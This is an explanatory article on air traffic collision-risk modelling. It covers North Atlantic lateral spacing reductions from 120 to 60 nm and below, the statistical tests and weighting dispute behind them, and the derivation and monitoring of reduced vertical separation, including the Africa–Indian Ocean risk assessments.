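| 60 nm | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ |

The target is 2 × 10⁻⁸. Under the normal curve, all three spacings meet it. Under the plain double exponential, 90 nm meets it but 60 nm does not. With a few blunders added, only 120 nm passes. At 90 nm, the estimates in the first two columns differ by a factor of about 32,000, although the standard deviation is the same.

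Collecting data helps only if the sample is large. In 1,000 flights, one would expect 1.7 aircraft more than 45 nm off track under the plain double exponential and 3.4 with the blunders added. One could easily miss that difference in a sample of that size, yet the two distributions lead to opposite decisions about 90 nm.

Researchers in the 1960s understood this. An annotated FAA bibliography by Bradbury (1978), in *Air Traffic Separation Studies*, summarises several of their papers. E. W. Anderson suggested in 1965 that long tails arise because navigation errors build on each other, since a crew begins each leg from wherever the previous one left it. Reich and a colleague wrote that rare, large errors were crucial to safe separation and that theory could not predict how often they occur, so the data had to come from real operations. In his 1964 report, Reich offered three descriptions of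 the tails so that decision makers could see how much the estimated risk depended on the choice.

### The measurements and the refusal

The FAA measured the navigation errors of civil jets over the North Atlantic for 18 months in 1962 and 1963, and four more data collections followed in 1965 and 1966. The results did not all agree, and R. G. Anderson of the Royal Aircraft Establishment looked for explanations. The planning group assembled a large set of radar traces from radars on land and on ships stationed in the ocean.

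Analysts mostly saw aircraft as they came back within radar range, so they had to assume that the errors measured there were typical of the whole crossing. The FAA regarded this as a worst case. If errors grow during a crossing, an aircraft will be furthest off track at the end, so the assumption overstates the risk in the middle.

By 1968 the group had applied the model to both spacings. It found that 120 nm met the target with the navigation equipment then in use but 90 nm did not, so the spacing stayed at 120 nm.

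The target arguably suited the existing system rather well. The spacing that airlines were already using would have failed a much stricter target, and the reduction would have passed a looser one. The FAA partly agreed. It held that the decision to pass 120 nm and reject 90 nm had calibrated the method by fixing what an estimate of 0.2 meant in practice. An estimate below the target indicated a level of risk that the group had already examined and accepted, even if the true accident rate was different. The target is therefore less absolute than it looks, but the group did not simply approve what the airlines wanted. It used the same target to reject a change they would have profited from.

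The refusal also depended on inputs that nobody knew exactly. Lloyd and Scott (1973), in *Application of Monte Carlo Methods to Estimation of Collision Risks*, later gave each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible risks. They used the proposed 90 nm spacing as their example.

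Such a range can be wide because the model multiplies its inputs. If five independent inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of two, the result is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. In the illustration above, the risk at 90 nm is less than four times the risk at 120 nm, so uncertainty of that size could exceed the difference. As with rival landing systems, comparing the two risks cancels some errors, such as a wrong wingspan or occupancy, but not an error in the shape of the tail of the distribution.

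### Criticisms of the model

Peter Brooker, a British specialist in air traffic risk, criticised the model for being abstract. It uses averages and probabilities, with no sequence of events that a pilot or controller would recognise. It plots the error of a crew that enters the wrong position into its navigation system on the same curve as the error of a crew that drifts in an unexpected wind, so an analyst can estimate the collision rate without learning what would reduce it.

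Investigating large errors separately can partly make up for this limitation. Sorting errors into categories would make the model more detailed, but it would then need far more data to reach the same confidence because, as the FAA pointed out, large errors are rare and those in any one category are rarer still. Reich's version could use the data that radar and traffic records already supplied.

Brooker's other criticism was that the model assumes no controller notices an aircraft is off track and no pilot sees the other aircraft and turns away. This was close to the truth for the North Atlantic in the 1960s, because controllers had no radar picture of the ocean. Ignoring the pilots who would occasionally have seen and avoided another aircraft made the risk estimate somewhat too high, which is the safer error when deciding whether to reduce a margin.

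Under radar control, the same omission would make the model nearly useless, because intervention is then the main protection. Ignoring it would make the risk estimate far too high, and including it would require estimating how often people notice a problem in time and how often they make it worse. Simpson and Ausrotas, at the Flight Transportation Laboratory, later proposed a separate framework for radar-controlled operations, but it needed a programme of research before it could be used.

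The model's independence assumptions are as suspect as its omission of controllers. It multiplies the sideways, vertical and lengthwise probabilities as though they were independent. If a failure disturbed both an aircraft's heading and its height-keeping, the product would be wrong, and radar data on sideways errors alone would not reveal the mistake.

One advantage of the model is that its weak points are easy to find. Anyone who doubted the 1968 result could ask how many aircraft the radar had tracked, which curve the analysts had fitted to the largest errors, or how busy they expected the tracks to become. In 1974, A. R. Kerstein of Princeton University tested the model's sensitivity to each of its twelve variables and concentrated on how to model the large errors.

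Analysts went on using and refining the Reich model. *Thirty Years of Modeling Midair Collisions* traces how collision risk models spread from the North Atlantic to the Pacific, to domestic airspace and to landings on closely spaced runways. The planning group still exists, and ICAO still tracks risk in the same airspace in its annual safety report, *NAT ASR 2025*.

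## Halving the North Atlantic spacing to 60 nautical miles

In the decade after the refusal, airlines fitted many aircraft with inertial and Omega navigation systems. An inertial system measures the aircraft's accelerations and calculates its position from them, so it needs no outside signal. Omega used very low-frequency radio signals that carried across whole oceans. The FAA judged both systems substantially more accurate and reliable than most of the equipment the 1968 result was based on.

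The case for closer tracks had also grown stronger, because traffic had increased and fuel had become much more expensive. *The Development of the Specification* (Brooker, 1979) describes how controllers laid out parallel tracks each day to suit the winds, with most traffic flying west in the afternoon and east in the early hours. Nearly everyone therefore wanted the same few tracks at the same time. Halving the spacing from 120 nm to 60 nm increases the number of tracks within 120 nm of the fastest route from three to five, counting the route itself.

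There was also a deadline, because many crews still navigated by Loran A, a chain of radio stations due to close at the end of 1977. Airlines asked the planning group what standard their replacement equipment would have to meet. *The First Year of MNPS* (White, 1979) gives two motives for setting a standard. ICAO had to keep the airspace acceptably safe while Loran A was phased out, and reducing the spacing could save money by using the advanced equipment that most aircraft already carried.

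The result was the minimum navigation performance specification. The planning group developed it in 1975, a regional ICAO meeting in Montreal agreed to it in September 1976, and it took effect on 29 December 1977.

### From the target to three limits

ICAO's *Report of the Limited North Atlantic Regional Air Navigation Meeting (1976)* (1976) gives the limits that aircraft had to meet:

- The standard deviation of their sideways errors must be less than 6.3 nm.
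- They must spend less than 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ of total flight time 30 nm or more off track.
- They must spend less than 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of total flight time between 50 and 70 nm off track.

The FAA's guide for small operators, *General Aviation Procedures for Flight in North Atlantic Minimum Navigation Performance Specifications* (1977), expresses the last two as one hour in 1,900 and one hour in 8,000. An aircraft more than 30 nm off track is closer to a neighbouring track than to its own, and one that is 50 to 70 nm off is effectively on that neighbouring track.

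The third limit is derived from the target, which traffic meets if C(60), the density for two aircraft being side by side, is at most 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ per nm.

1. Aircraft on neighbouring tracks usually end up side by side because one is near its own track and the other has strayed the whole 60 nm. Either can be the stray, so C(60) is about twice f(60), the density of single-aircraft errors at 60 nm.
2. So f(60) can be at most half of 6.45 × 10⁻⁶, or 3.225 × 10⁻⁶ per nm.
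3. If the density is fairly flat around 60 nm, the share of time in a band is the density times the width of the band. The band from 50 to 70 nm is 20 nm wide and exists on both sides of the track, which makes 40 nm.
4. The limit is therefore 40 × 3.225 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴.

For the second limit, the planners used the mixture of two double exponentials that fitted their radar data. Many versions of this curve meet the target exactly, each giving a different share of flight time beyond 30 nm, and the planners took the smallest share.

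Their number is easy to reproduce. Suppose ordinary errors are negligible at 30 nm, and a fraction α of observations are blunders with an average error of k. Then C(60) is about (α/k)e^(−60/k), and the share of observations beyond 30 nm is αe^(−30/k). If C(60) is exactly at its limit, that share equals 6.45 × 10⁻⁶ × k × e^(30/k), which has a minimum of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ when k is 30 nm.

The limit on standard deviation, by contrast, gave national authorities a way to certify equipment, because a few flights are enough to estimate a standard deviation. The FAA's guide accepted existing dual inertial systems without further flight evaluation. Operators of some other systems could qualify with a flight of at least 1,000 nm on which the error stayed within 4 nm at three points at least an hour's flying apart. Such a check can catch a badly installed receiver, but only monitoring ordinary traffic could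 reveal much about an error that occurs once in thousands of hours.

The third limit is also not enough on its own to keep the collision rate within the target. If errors followed a single double exponential curve with an average of 5.6 nm, traffic would just meet that limit, but its estimated collision rate would be 1.8 times the target. This traffic would still not meet the full specification, because it would fail the other two limits.

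### Testing traffic against the limit

Radar stations could count the aircraft that were 50 to 70 nm off track when they came within range. If errors at that point were typical of the whole crossing, the share of aircraft in that band equalled the share of flight time spent in it. The analysts still had to decide how many flights to observe and how many aircraft in that band to tolerate.

They tested two hypotheses, that the true share was at the limit, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, or that it was twice that, 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. Failing traffic that met the limit would keep the tracks 120 nm apart and make airlines burn fuel unnecessarily, so the FAA called this the costly error. The unsafe error was to pass traffic at twice the limit, which would let aircraft fly 60 nm apart with a collision risk above the target. The group decided to hold the chance of each error to 5%.

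When strays are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. If m is the expected number, the chance of seeing exactly n is e^(−m)mⁿ/n!. The FAA gives the required fixed sample as 120,900 flights, which would contain an average of 15.7 strays at the limit and 31.4 at twice the limit. The cut-off that fits these figures is 22, because there is a 5% chance of seeing 23 or more strays at the limit and the same chance of seeing 22 or fewer at twice the limit.

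Distinguishing a collision rate from double that rate is the same statistical problem, but it would take about 2,400 years of accident data. Aircraft stray off course so much more often than they collide that, with 300 crossings a day and radar monitoring every one, collecting the sample would take 13 months.

The alternative was a sequential test, in which analysts update the result after every flight and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After N flights with n strays, the data are 2ⁿ × e^(−0.00013N) times as likely at twice the limit as at the limit. In the standard form of the test, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, analysts who accept a 5% chance of each type of error fail the traffic when this ratio reaches 19 and pass it when the ratio falls to 1/19. The table shows what this rule implies.

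| Strays seen | Flights needed to pass | Fail if all came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,600 | – |
| 5 | 49,300 | 4,000 flights |
| 10 | 76,000 | 30,700 flights |
| 15 | 102,600 | 57,300 flights |

The analysts keep counting as long as the result falls between the two columns. If traffic is exactly at the limit, the expected sample is under 70,000 flights, and a decision comes sooner if traffic is much better or much worse than the limit. The group chose this version. The FAA pointed out that announcing a result while the plan still calls for more data raises the chance of a wrong decision above 5%.

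Even when analysts follow the plan, the 5% figure applies only to traffic at twice the limit or worse. Traffic at 1.5 times the limit would pass the fixed-sample test about 40% of the time.

### What the radars found

In August 1977 the FAA's guide told operators to expect 60 nm spacing in October 1978, "contingent upon supportive statistical data". It also warned that ICAO might have to widen the spacing again if there were too many large errors.

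Early observations, mostly from the radar at Shannon in Ireland, confirmed that traffic met the target at 120 nm but did not show that it met the limits for 60 nm. Regular testing began in early 1978, but the planning group still could not be confident enough about the third limit to approve the reduction. ICAO's Council moved the starting date from 5 October 1978 to 19 April 1979. In March 1979 it deferred the change without setting a new date, and asked its Secretary General to write to member states about the difficulties and ask for their help in getting operators to comply.

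Human error caused much of the trouble. There were more waypoint errors than expected, in which a crew steers for the wrong point, for example after entering the wrong coordinates. There were also more air traffic control loop errors, in which a controller and a crew have different understandings of the cleared route. Better equipment does not prevent either kind, because an accurate inertial system follows the route the crew enters even if that route is wrong. One degree of latitude is 60 nm, so a single wrong digit could put an aircraft on the next track. Some analysts saw signs of a second peak in the errors at about 60 nm.

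A peak at 60 nm undermines the derivation of the third limit, which assumed the density was flat there. Suppose 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of aircraft fly the neighbouring track by mistake, and every aircraft follows the track it is on with an average error of k. Two aircraft on the same track are side by side with density 1/(4k), so C(60) is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴/(4k). If k is 5 nm, this is almost exactly the permitted 6.45 × 10⁻⁶. If k is 1 nm, it is five times the permitted value, even though the traffic easily satisfies the first two limits and is only just at the third.

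Accurate navigation thus makes a blunder more dangerous, because the stray aircraft and the one it threatens both stay close to the same line. The FAA concluded that if such a peak existed, the specification would also need a rule to keep ordinary errors from becoming too small. Airspace authorities later adopted deliberate offsets as a practical remedy. According to OPSGROUP, an information service for flight crews and operators, North Atlantic crews have been able to fly up to 2 nm to the right of their track, in steps of 0.1 nm, since 2019.

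### The dispute over weighting

While the authorities worked to reduce these errors, some members of the planning group proposed counting them differently. A crew that steers for a point 60 nm too far north drifts off track gradually. If it flies a straight line, it is less than 50 nm off for the first five sixths of the leg. Radar at the end of that leg shows the aircraft 60 nm off track, and the original method treats this sighting as typical of the whole ocean.

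The proposal was to average the risk from a waypoint error over the distance between waypoints and to weight each observed error by its cause. Applying this to the existing data usually lowered the estimated collision risk.

Weighting makes physical sense because an error that threatens another aircraft for ten minutes is less dangerous than one that does so for three hours. Averaging also suits a target of accidents per flying hour, since a passenger bears the total risk of the crossing, and a dangerous quarter of an hour matters less if the rest of the flight is very safe. If the original method overstated the risk, airlines were paying for a margin that the target did not require.

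The American side objected that weighting would lower the estimate without lowering the risk. The group had calibrated its target with the original model in 1968, so a less conservative model needed a stricter target.

Suppose the original model puts the risk at 60 nm at 3 × 10⁻⁸, which fails the target of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Weighting halves the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, so the same traffic passes. But if weighting would also have halved the 1968 estimates, the equivalent target is 1 × 10⁻⁸, and the traffic fails again.

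How far the target should fall depends on what caused the large errors of the 1960s. If crews mainly drifted off course for hours, weighting would hardly change the old estimates, and the target could stay roughly where it was. If they often steered for the wrong point, the target would need to be much lower. Analysts could have checked by applying the weights to the old radar traces, as far as the traces revealed the cause of each error. The FAA's paper reports no such calculation, so it shows that the target needed re-examination but not how much stricter it should have been.

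The paper also argued that averaging changed what counted as safe. The original method kept estimated risk below the target at every point of the crossing, whereas an average lets a very safe stretch compensate for a dangerous one. The FAA accepted that decision makers could choose averaging, but wanted them to do so openly.

Its statistical objection is harder to answer. Weighted errors don't follow a simple Poisson distribution, so the thresholds of the sequential test no longer give 5% chances of a wrong decision. A weighted total of ten could come from ten errors with full weight or from sixty with a weight of one sixth. Chance alone would typically shift the total by about 3.2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second, but the proposed test treated the two alike. A proper test would have to handle each kind of error separately, which would take far more flights.

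There was also no mid-ocean data to confirm that crews behaved as the weights assumed. Coastal radar could not show how often aircraft strayed at earlier waypoints and returned to their tracks before coming within range.

The FAA did think sorting errors by cause was worthwhile for preventing them. It held that the authorities had to remove easily avoidable errors whether or not traffic met the target. For instance, if crews check each other's coordinates before entering them, fewer aircraft stray off course, and both the estimated and the actual risk fall.

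### The decision of 1980

The planning group met in Paris in March 1980. ICAO's *EUR NAT DOCS*, an index of its reports, also lists a follow-up special coordination meeting. On 18 June the ICAO Council approved 30 October 1980 as the start date for the new spacing. Its published decision is a single sentence that gives the date but no reasons.

The FAA's paper, which appeared five months after the change, is only a little more informative. It says that the reduction kept risk within the agreed level and that the planning group had considered the new methods. It doesn't say whether the traffic had passed the original sequential test by then, and it describes the dispute over weighting as unresolved.

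There are two plausible explanations for the approval. The remedial work may have reduced errors enough for the traffic to pass without weighting. Fifteen months passed between the deferral and the approval, which at 300 crossings a day is about 137,000 flights, more than enough for a new test. Alternatively, the weighted estimates may have persuaded members who could not get a clear answer from the original test. The FAA attacked weighting at length after the spacing had already changed, so the weighted estimates likely had some influence, but this does not prove that they decided the matter.

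The FAA called the reduction "an accomplished fact" and did not ask for a return to 120 nm. It wanted weighting kept out of the standing procedure until someone had re-examined it together with the target, the limits and the tests.

### Closer spacing with satellite reports

The 1976 specification lasted for decades. ICAO's *NAT Doc 007* (2016) records that the airspace's name referred to the specification until 4 February 2016, when the name changed as part of a move to performance-based navigation. Under this worldwide approach, regulators specify how accurately an aircraft must navigate and leave the choice of equipment to the operator. ICAO's *Some of the Achievements* traces the idea to the North Atlantic specification.

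Later reductions relied on better communication as well as better navigation. Aircraft began to report their positions automatically by satellite, and controllers and crews could exchange text messages. *Trial Implementation of 25 Nautical Mile Lateral Separation Minimum* (2015), a Canadian notice to airlines, announced a trial of this spacing in Gander airspace, controlled from Canada, and Shanwick airspace, which covers the eastern half of the ocean. According to *Performance Based Communications Surveillance (PBCS) in the North Atlantic Organized Track System* (2018), a bulletin from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, permanent tracks half a degree of latitude apart replaced the trial on 29 March 2018. Crews could use them only if their aircraft met standards for communication and position reporting.

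In March 2019, satellites began picking up the position signals that aircraft broadcast continuously. NATS says this gave its oceanic controllers real-time positions for the first time. OPSGROUP reports that the minimum sideways spacing fell to 19 nm that year for fully equipped aircraft.

The spacing now depends on what an aircraft can do. The first three rows below come from the FAA's *Chapter 8. Offshore/Oceanic Procedures*, which applies to airspace under US control, and the last comes from OPSGROUP.

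| Sideways minimum | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| 60 nm | Approval under the 1976 specification |
| 50 nm | Navigation within 10 nm of track for 95% of flight time, in certain US-controlled areas |
| 23 nm | Navigation within 4 nm for 95% of flight time, messages completed within 240 seconds, position reports delivered within 180 seconds |
| 19 nm | The same, plus continuous position broadcasts |

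The time limits matter because controllers can now intervene. An aircraft flying at 480 knots and 10 degrees off course moves sideways at 83 knots. In the seven minutes allowed for a position report and a message, it strays about 10 nm. Waiting for the next scheduled report adds to that distance, but continuous broadcasts remove most of the wait.

Human mistakes remain the main source of large errors. The *New York West Airspace Horizontal Safety Monitoring Report* (2022), from the FAA's monitoring service, NAARMO, covers a neighbouring area where the minimum spacing fell to 50 nm in 2008 and, for suitably equipped aircraft, to 30 nm in 2013. Reviewers found 13 deviations there in 2021 that added to the risk. Six came from poor coordination between control units, three from loop errors and two from crews who followed their original flight plan instead of their clearance. Only one came from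 equipment failure.

NAARMO now enters the duration of each sideways deviation into its risk model, along with the number of tracks the aircraft crossed. Short deviations therefore count for less than long ones, as the advocates of weighting wanted, but analysts estimate each duration individually instead of assuming it from the type of error. The deviations of 2021 lasted 119 minutes in total, or about one hour in every 150,000 flown. Two of them, lasting 34 and 29 minutes, made up more than half of that time, so a single long deviation can noticeably change the year's risk estimate.

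## Halving vertical separation at high altitude

For over thirty years, aircraft cruising above 29,000 feet had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the distance required lower down, because altimeters are less accurate at high altitude. An altimeter calculates height from air pressure. Air gets thinner with altitude, so the same pressure error produces a larger height error. An error of one hectopascal, about a thousandth of the pressure at sea level, shifts the reading by 27 feet at sea level and by about 110 feet at 40,000 feet.

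According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), authorities recognised this loss of accuracy in the late 1950s and introduced the 2,000-foot minimum in 1960. They based the 29,000-foot threshold mainly on how high aircraft could then fly, rather than on measurements. When ICAO adopted the threshold worldwide in 1966, it already thought some regions might soon return to a 1,000-foot minimum, and its rules let them do so under set conditions.

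No region succeeded in halving vertical separation at high altitude until 1997. Planners agreed that professional judgement could not justify the change without a rigorous risk assessment, and ICAO attributes the failure of early attempts mainly to the lack of a clear method for assessing the risk. Reich's model already included vertical overlap, but to use the model, analysts had to know how often aircraft strayed from their levels by hundreds of feet. Crews and controllers could not see much of that error, so ordinary flight records did not contain it.

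The fuel shortages of the mid-1970s made the question more pressing. In 1980 an ICAO panel of separation experts concluded that the potential benefits justified the cost and time of a major study. From 1982, Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four members of Eurocontrol studied how accurately aircraft held their levels and how often aircraft on neighbouring levels passed each other.

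Some analysts then fitted a single curve to all the height errors. Others fitted a curve to each group of similar aircraft and combined the curves in proportion to how much each group flew. ICAO thinks the second method is likely to be more accurate because it corrects for a sample that does not match the real mix of traffic. The panel considered the results in December 1988.

### One target for equipment, another for all causes

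The studies also needed a limit on acceptable risk. They mostly projected past accident rates to about the year 2000, allowed for some improvement, and assigned a share of the total to vertical collisions. The resulting targets ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. The panel chose 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which allows one collision per 800 million flight hours.

This target covers only technical risk, the risk of collision from errors in altimeters and height-keeping equipment. It assumes that controllers have assigned the right levels and that crews are trying to hold them. It leaves out turbulence, emergency descents and human mistakes. In 1988 the panel likewise concluded only that 1,000 feet was "technically feasible", meaning that industry could build and maintain accurate enough equipment, provided that ICAO also introduced an equipment standard, new procedures and thorough monitoring.

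ICAO at first told regional authorities only to make sure that the change did not increase the risk from human errors and emergencies. The North Atlantic planning group wanted a numeric limit, because years of investigating navigation blunders had convinced it that human error deserved at least as much attention as equipment. It added an overall target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for collisions after a loss of vertical separation from any cause. If equipment used its full allowance, half of the overall target would remain for human errors and emergencies.

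On 27 March 1997 the North Atlantic became the first region to halve the minimum vertical separation between aircraft at high altitude to 1,000 feet, a change known as RVSM (reduced vertical separation minimum). ICAO now recommends that other regions take the same overall risk target into account when they set their own.

### From the target to limits on height errors

To turn the technical target into a requirement for aircraft, the panel had to assume how busy the airspace would be and how accurately aircraft would follow their routes. The requirement follows from ICAO's published values in four steps.

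1. A typical aircraft passes 2.5 oncoming aircraft an hour on the same route, one level above or below.
2. Sideways errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 nm, which gives a 5.8% chance that two aircraft overlap sideways as they pass. A typical aircraft therefore flies directly over or under another one 2.5 × 0.058 = 0.145 times an hour, or about once every seven hours.
3. Each of these passes is a collision if the aircraft have also lost the 1,000 feet between them. Allowing about 4% extra for aircraft that drift into each other during a pass, the accident rate is 0.15 × Pz, where Pz is the probability that two aircraft on neighbouring levels overlap vertically.
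4. Setting 0.15 × Pz equal to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ gives a maximum Pz of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

That probability can't be measured directly, so the panel translated it into four limits on height error, which is the difference between the level an aircraft should be flying at and its actual level. The aircraft population as a whole has to meet all four limits at once.

| Size of height error | Largest permitted share of errors | Roughly |
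|---|---|---|
| Over 300 feet | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 500 |
| Over 500 feet | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 290,000 |
| Over 650 feet | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 6 million |
| 950 to 1,050 feet | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 59 million |

The limit in the last row equals the maximum Pz. As with the lateral specification, the usual danger is that one aircraft strays the whole distance. The model treats aircraft as 50 feet tall, so this means an error of 950 to 1,050 feet. Either aircraft can stray, which doubles the chance, but only errors towards the other aircraft count, which halves it. Two aircraft could also meet if each strayed 500 feet, but under the limits both would make errors that large at most once in about 80 billion times.

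The limits allow far more large errors than a normal curve would produce, so good everyday accuracy is weak evidence about the errors that cause collisions. If errors followed a normal curve that just met the 300-foot limit, only about one in 10²² would exceed 950 feet.

The traffic assumption left a wide margin. In European airspace, for instance, the panel found the equivalent of 0.575 oncoming passes an hour, less than a quarter of the permitted 2.5. A region may have busier routes if its aircraft are spread more widely around the centreline, as long as the product of passing frequency and the probability of lateral overlap stays within 0.145. It may also allow more passes if height-keeping is much better than required, though ICAO urges caution because aircraft new to the area need only meet the standard limit. Pz, the probability of vertical overlap, may never exceed 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

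Satellite navigation has since reduced this margin, because aircraft that follow the centreline closely are more likely to be directly above one another. Moek and Smeltink (2007) calculated in *Revised Pre-Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* that if every aircraft navigated by satellite, the chance of sideways overlap would be 23.7% instead of 5.8%. That would cut the permitted number of passes from 2.5 an hour to about 0.6.

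### An error that nobody on board can see

Suppose a controller assigns an aircraft to 35,000 feet, but its altimeter reads 200 feet too low. The autopilot climbs until the display shows 35,000, which puts the aircraft at 35,200. The crew sees 35,000 on the display, and so does the controller, because the aircraft's transponder takes its height from the same altimeter system.

Crews can catch some faults by comparing instruments. ICAO requires two independent altimeter systems and tells crews to check every hour that the two systems agree within 200 feet. This check reveals a fault in one system but not an error that affects both, such as when the airflow over the pressure sensors differs from what the designers assumed.

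The only way to find such an error is to measure the aircraft's height without using its altimeter. Ground stations called height-monitoring units do this as aircraft fly over them, and portable GPS units do it from on board. Analysts then compare the measured height with the true height of the flight level, a surface of constant air pressure that rises and falls with the weather. The difference is the total height error. ICAO wants the error in these measurements to average zero, with a standard deviation of at most 50 feet.

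The total error is the altimeter's error plus the aircraft's deviation from its assigned level, as shown on the altimeter. Controllers' radar can measure this deviation because the transponder reports the displayed height every few seconds. Subtracting the deviation from the total error leaves the altimeter's error. In the example above, the monitoring unit would find the aircraft 200 feet too high and the transponder would report it exactly on its level, so all 200 feet would come from the altimeter. Transponders report heights only to the nearest 100 feet, so analysts average repeated samples.

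The two components call for different sampling. An aircraft's altimeter error tends to stay nearly the same from flight to flight unless the aircraft is damaged or repaired, although it can grow somewhat with age. One measurement is therefore a good guide to the error on future flights, and the ideal is to measure every aircraft once. Large failures to hold height usually last only 30 to 180 seconds, so monitoring agencies look for them wherever they have radar coverage.

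In the North Atlantic, monitoring covered about 80% of the aircraft expected to use the airspace. Where monitoring every aircraft is impossible, ICAO wants data on every approved aircraft type and every combination of type and operator. Aircraft of the same type can share an altimeter error, which comparing them with each other would never reveal.

Even a large monitoring programme cannot verify the strictest limit by counting errors. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ of errors fall between 950 and 1,050 feet would take about 180 million independent measurements, with none in that band. Analysts instead combine the fitted curves for altimeter error and height-holding to calculate how often two aircraft would overlap. As with sideways errors, the result depends on the tail of the curve.

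Measurement error also complicates decisions about individual aircraft. An aircraft fails the standard if its altimeter error reaches 245 feet, but acting on every reading of 245 would punish some operators for errors in the monitoring equipment. In an example scheme from ICAO, a measured altimeter error of 300 feet or more counts as a failure, and one of 160 feet or more marks the aircraft for attention.

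When an aircraft fails a height-keeping check, the regional monitoring agency informs the operator and the national authority, which help it look for the cause. The authority can suspend or revoke the operator's approval if the investigation doesn't resolve the problem. After a repair, an independent system has to measure the aircraft again as soon as possible.

ICAO allows analysts to drop a large error from later risk calculations once someone has removed its cause. That is reasonable if the fault was specific to one aircraft. But if other operators are making the same maintenance mistake, dropping the error would make the fleet look safer than it is.

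### How human error enters the estimate

Better altimeters do not prevent errors such as a crew climbing to a level that the controller never assigned. To estimate how much these errors add to the overall risk, monitoring agencies collect reports of large height deviations, which are departures of 300 feet or more from the assigned level for any reason. A group of controllers, pilots and technical specialists reviews each report, decides whether the deviation created a risk of collision, and classifies its cause.

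How long the aircraft spent at the wrong level matters most. An aircraft climbing through another level at 1,500 feet a minute overlaps vertically with traffic there for about four seconds. Two aircraft flying at the same level overlap vertically about 45% of the time, so ten minutes at a wrong level amounts to four and a half minutes of overlap. By this measure, a ten-minute stay is as dangerous as about 67 such crossings.

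ICAO notes that incident reports rarely give the duration, so North Atlantic analysts use cautious standard values when it is missing. In Europe, where controllers have radar, analysts also estimate the chance that a controller notices the problem but fails to prevent a collision. Analysts can use height-keeping data from other regions, because a given aircraft type should hold its height equally well anywhere, but not data on human error, which depends on local procedures, communications and training.

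### Africa before the reduction

The Africa and Indian Ocean region planned to adopt 1,000-foot vertical separation on 28 September 2006. Its monitoring agency commissioned the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory to estimate the risk in advance. *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean* (Moek and Smeltink, 2005) found that the equipment was good enough but the overall risk was far too high. Moek and Smeltink repeated the assessment two years later with data for 2006.

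| Fatal accidents per flight hour | Target | 2005 estimate | 2007 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical risk | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.027 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Overall risk | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 65.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 15.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The overall risk was thirteen times the target in 2005 and three times the target in 2007. A second model used in 2005 gave a figure of 342.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the choice of model alone changed the estimate by a factor of five. The decision was the same under either model because both estimates were far above the target.

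By 2007 equipment accounted for less than 0.2% of the estimated overall risk. The rest came from a small number of incidents.

| Source of risk in the 2007 assessment | Recorded exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft at a wrong level along a route | 2 events, about 25 minutes in total | 8.75 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Aircraft climbing or descending through others' levels | 31 levels crossed | 4.35 × 10⁻⁹ |
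| Aircraft on crossing routes that reached their separate levels too late | 5 events, about 34 minutes in total | 2.27 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Equipment | – | 0.03 × 10⁻⁹ |

In a year with almost 600,000 recorded flight hours, two aircraft that spent 25 minutes at the wrong level were enough to exceed the entire target. With so few events, one more or one fewer can change the result substantially.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement since 2005 was real, because missing reports may explain part of it. In 2005, the risk from deviations of a few hundred feet that did not reach another level was enough to exceed the overall target on its own. In 2007, Moek and Smeltink had only one such deviation, and it added almost nothing to the estimated risk. But the states had not reported any large height deviations through the official channel in 2006, so the assessment relied on a separate collection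 of near-miss reports.

Lower estimates of how often aircraft passed one another also reduced the result. The biggest drop was in one central African control area, and its cause was unknown. For technical risk, analysts had replaced a cautious approximation with a more exact calculation, so part of that fifty-fold fall came from the change in method.

The traffic data had large gaps too. Sixteen of the thirty participating control areas supplied no usable data for counting passes. About 60% of the flight hours came from an outside estimate for Cape Town and Johannesburg, and leaving out those two areas would have nearly tripled the estimated overall risk. The assessment also excluded four incidents for missing details, but it didn't count the protection from collision-avoidance systems, which warn crews at the last moment. Moek and Smeltink thought the margin on technical risk was large enough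 to cover the uncertainty, but urged caution about the overall figure.

The region did not go ahead in 2006. ICAO records a regional task force's draft conclusion that states should report incidents strictly and take the remedial action the assessment called for. Moek and Smeltink had warned that better reporting would at first raise the estimated risk, because the earlier figure left out unreported incidents. In 2007 they recommended at least one more assessment, using that year's data, before the change.

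The region then prepared a broader safety case. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008) states that measuring collision risk against the target is not enough to show that the change will be safe. The safety case therefore also drew on a hazard study and on each country's safety plan. Including the hazard study was sensible, since such a study can reveal a dangerous procedure before it causes any incidents. But a country's plan to reduce errors is weaker evidence of safety than a measured reduction.

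The new minimum took effect on 25 September 2008. AINonline (2008) reported ICAO's estimate that it would save $85 million a year, along with 250,000 tons of carbon dioxide. If the overall risk was still as high as in the 2007 assessment, the region began with three times the risk its own policy allowed. Seven months later, a regional meeting expressed concern about what ICAO calls a "huge decline" in the safety data states were sending in. Once the states had approval, they lost a strong reason to supply the data.

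### Results after the reduction

Monitoring is supposed to continue for as long as aircraft use the smaller minimum. EUROCONTROL, for example, published *The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (2004) to show that European operations still satisfied the safety case made before the change. ICAO asks every region to assess its risk at least once a year.

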